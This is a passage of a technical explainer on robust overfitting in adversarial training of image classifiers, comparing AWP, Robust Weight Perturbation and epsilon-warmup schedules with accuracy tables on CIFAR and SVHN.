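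Their method, Robust Weight Perturbation, builds on this by computing the weight change at each step only from images whose loss is at most a threshold c. It takes up to ten uphill steps, stopping early once every loss in the batch exceeds c. Early in training, most losses are above c, so the method hardly perturbs the weights.

In the two-example batch above, a threshold of 1 would select only the easy example. A perturbation of the same length, 1, would then move the weights from (3, 4) to (2, 4). This would raise the easy example's loss from 0.049 to 0.127 and leave the hard example's loss at 1.313. AWP raised the easy example's loss only to 0.062 because it moved the weights mainly in the direction that increased the hard example's loss.

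Robust Weight Perturbation selects images with "small loss", but its best threshold on CIFAR-10 was 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of only 18% for the correct class. The selected images therefore include many that the network has barely learned and some that it gets wrong.

The table compares the methods on 18-layer networks with a per-pixel bound, again under twenty-step PGD.

| Dataset | Ordinary, best / last | AWP, best / last | Robust Weight Perturbation, best / last |
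|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.2% / 45.1% | 59.5% / 55.2% | 61.2% / 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.3% / 45.1% | 55.5% / 54.6% | 58.6% / 58.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.8% / 21.0% | 30.9% / 30.5% | 31.2% / 30.6% |

Robust Weight Perturbation's advantage over AWP depends on the attack. On a wide residual network with ordinary adversarial training, it was 4.3 points better than AWP under twenty-step PGD but only 0.8 points better under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class instead of using cross-entropy. Part of the larger gain may therefore reflect resistance specific to attacks on the cross-entropy loss. With TRADES, however, the advantage was smaller under PGD (1.3 points) than under the Carlini-Wagner attack (2.2 points).

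### Flatness or less fitting

The loss-group experiment is evidence against a simple version of the flatness explanation, in which any training against weight changes would reduce robust overfitting. It doesn't refute a version in which only some weight perturbations flatten the loss. Late in training, many images have a small loss, and the average loss is sharp if a slight weight change greatly increases those losses. Perturbing the weights against small-loss images may be the part of AWP that flattens the loss at this stage.

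Yu's group measured accuracy but not flatness, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The most useful addition would be to measure the flatness of the network trained against large-loss images only. If its adversarial loss became flatter and it still overfitted, flatness would not be enough to prevent overfitting. If its loss stayed sharp, the result would be consistent with the flatness explanation.

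Removing training images gives evidence about robust overfitting without perturbing the weights. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu's group trained an 18-layer network with ε = 8/255 and left out images whose loss fell within chosen ranges. Leaving out small-loss images eliminated robust overfitting, while leaving out large-loss images did not. The comparison isn't quite even, because they removed small-loss images from the start but waited until about epoch 100 to remove large-loss images, to keep training stable.

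They then separated images whose loss was already small before the learning-rate drop from those whose loss became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting. This largely reconciles the small-loss explanation with the one based on memorizing hard examples, because the harmful images were those the network fit only late in training, not the easiest in the dataset.

Weight perturbation reduces this late fitting. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* examined a network trained with weight perturbation that targets only small-loss images, as in Robust Weight Perturbation. At epoch 200, the network still assigned the correct class an average probability of only about 0.4 on the training data.

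It isn't obvious how the perturbation prevents fitting, because training on a raised loss produces a larger gradient, which by itself pushes the network to fit the image more strongly. In the two-example batch, perturbing against the easy example gives a step to w = (3.060, 3.909), so the weight that the easy example relies on grows more than in an ordinary step. In a linear model, then, the perturbation doesn't slow fitting. In a deep network, the gradient at the perturbed weights may point in a direction that does little to reduce the loss at the original weights, particularly when the fit depends on precise weight values. Memorized images are the most likely to be fitted with such precise values, and for them flatness and reduced fitting are hard to separate.

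Reduced fitting can't account for all of AWP's benefit. An early-stopped network also fits its training images poorly, but on CIFAR-10 it reached 52.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 55.4% for AWP. One explanation is that AWP lets the network keep training at a low learning rate without memorizing as much. Rice and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate initially improves robustness, and early stopping cuts that improvement short. Yu's group likewise attributes most of AWP's gain to the suppression of robust overfitting. Another explanation is that flatter weights generalize better even at the same training loss. These experiments can't test that explanation because none of them matched the networks' training losses.

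### Starting with a weaker attack

Liu and colleagues adjusted the perturbation strength, ε, instead of perturbing the weights. They had found that a large ε slows early training. In the first 2,000 updates, networks trained with a larger ε had smaller gradients and moved away from their initial weights more slowly. In small networks with a large ε, all the units in a layer can permanently stop activating, so the classifier's output no longer depends on its input.

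Their remedy is to begin with a small ε and raise it to its target over a warmup period of D epochs. The linear schedule at epoch d is

ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

and the cosine schedule replaces d/D with ½(1 − cos(πd/D)). Both schedules keep ε between zero and the target. With ε_min = 0 and ε_max = 8/255, the linear schedule reaches 2/255 after a quarter of the warmup, and the cosine schedule reaches about 1.2/255.

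In the full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, Liu and colleagues also reset the learning rate and ε after epochs 100 and 150. They save the network at the end of each of the three periods and combine the saved networks' predictions. The table gives the error of 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run here for 100 steps to maximize cross-entropy.

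| ε during training | One network, no resets | Three networks, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 57.26% | 50.29% |
| Cosine warmup | 56.16% | 49.71% |
| Linear warmup | 55.69% | 49.73% |

Linear warmup of ε reduced the error of a single network by 1.57 points, about ten times the standard deviation between runs. Resetting the learning rate and combining three networks reduced error by 6.97 points without warmup, and adding linear warmup reduced it by only another 0.56 points. Most of the full method's improvement therefore comes from the ensemble and the resets rather than from changing ε.

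The combined version also increased clean error, from 18.6% to 21.0% with a constant ε. It requires no extra training epochs, but each prediction needs three networks. The resets might also reduce robust overfitting, because each period ends after at most 100 epochs, whereas the single networks were tested after 200 epochs on one schedule. The table doesn't distinguish this effect from the benefit of averaging three sets of predictions.

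The results were less clear on MNIST. Linear warmup of ε lowered the error under the same attack from 15.2% to 13.9%, but the standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 points. It more clearly widened the range of learning rates at which training succeeded. Warming up the learning rate instead of ε didn't have the same effect.

Liu and colleagues compare these schedules by their error rates, which don't measure whether warmup led to flatter weights. Measuring the Hessian of the single networks would be informative, because they all finish training with the same ε and so minimize the same adversarial loss at the end. Any difference in sharpness would have to come from the path of training, not from a difference in the loss function.
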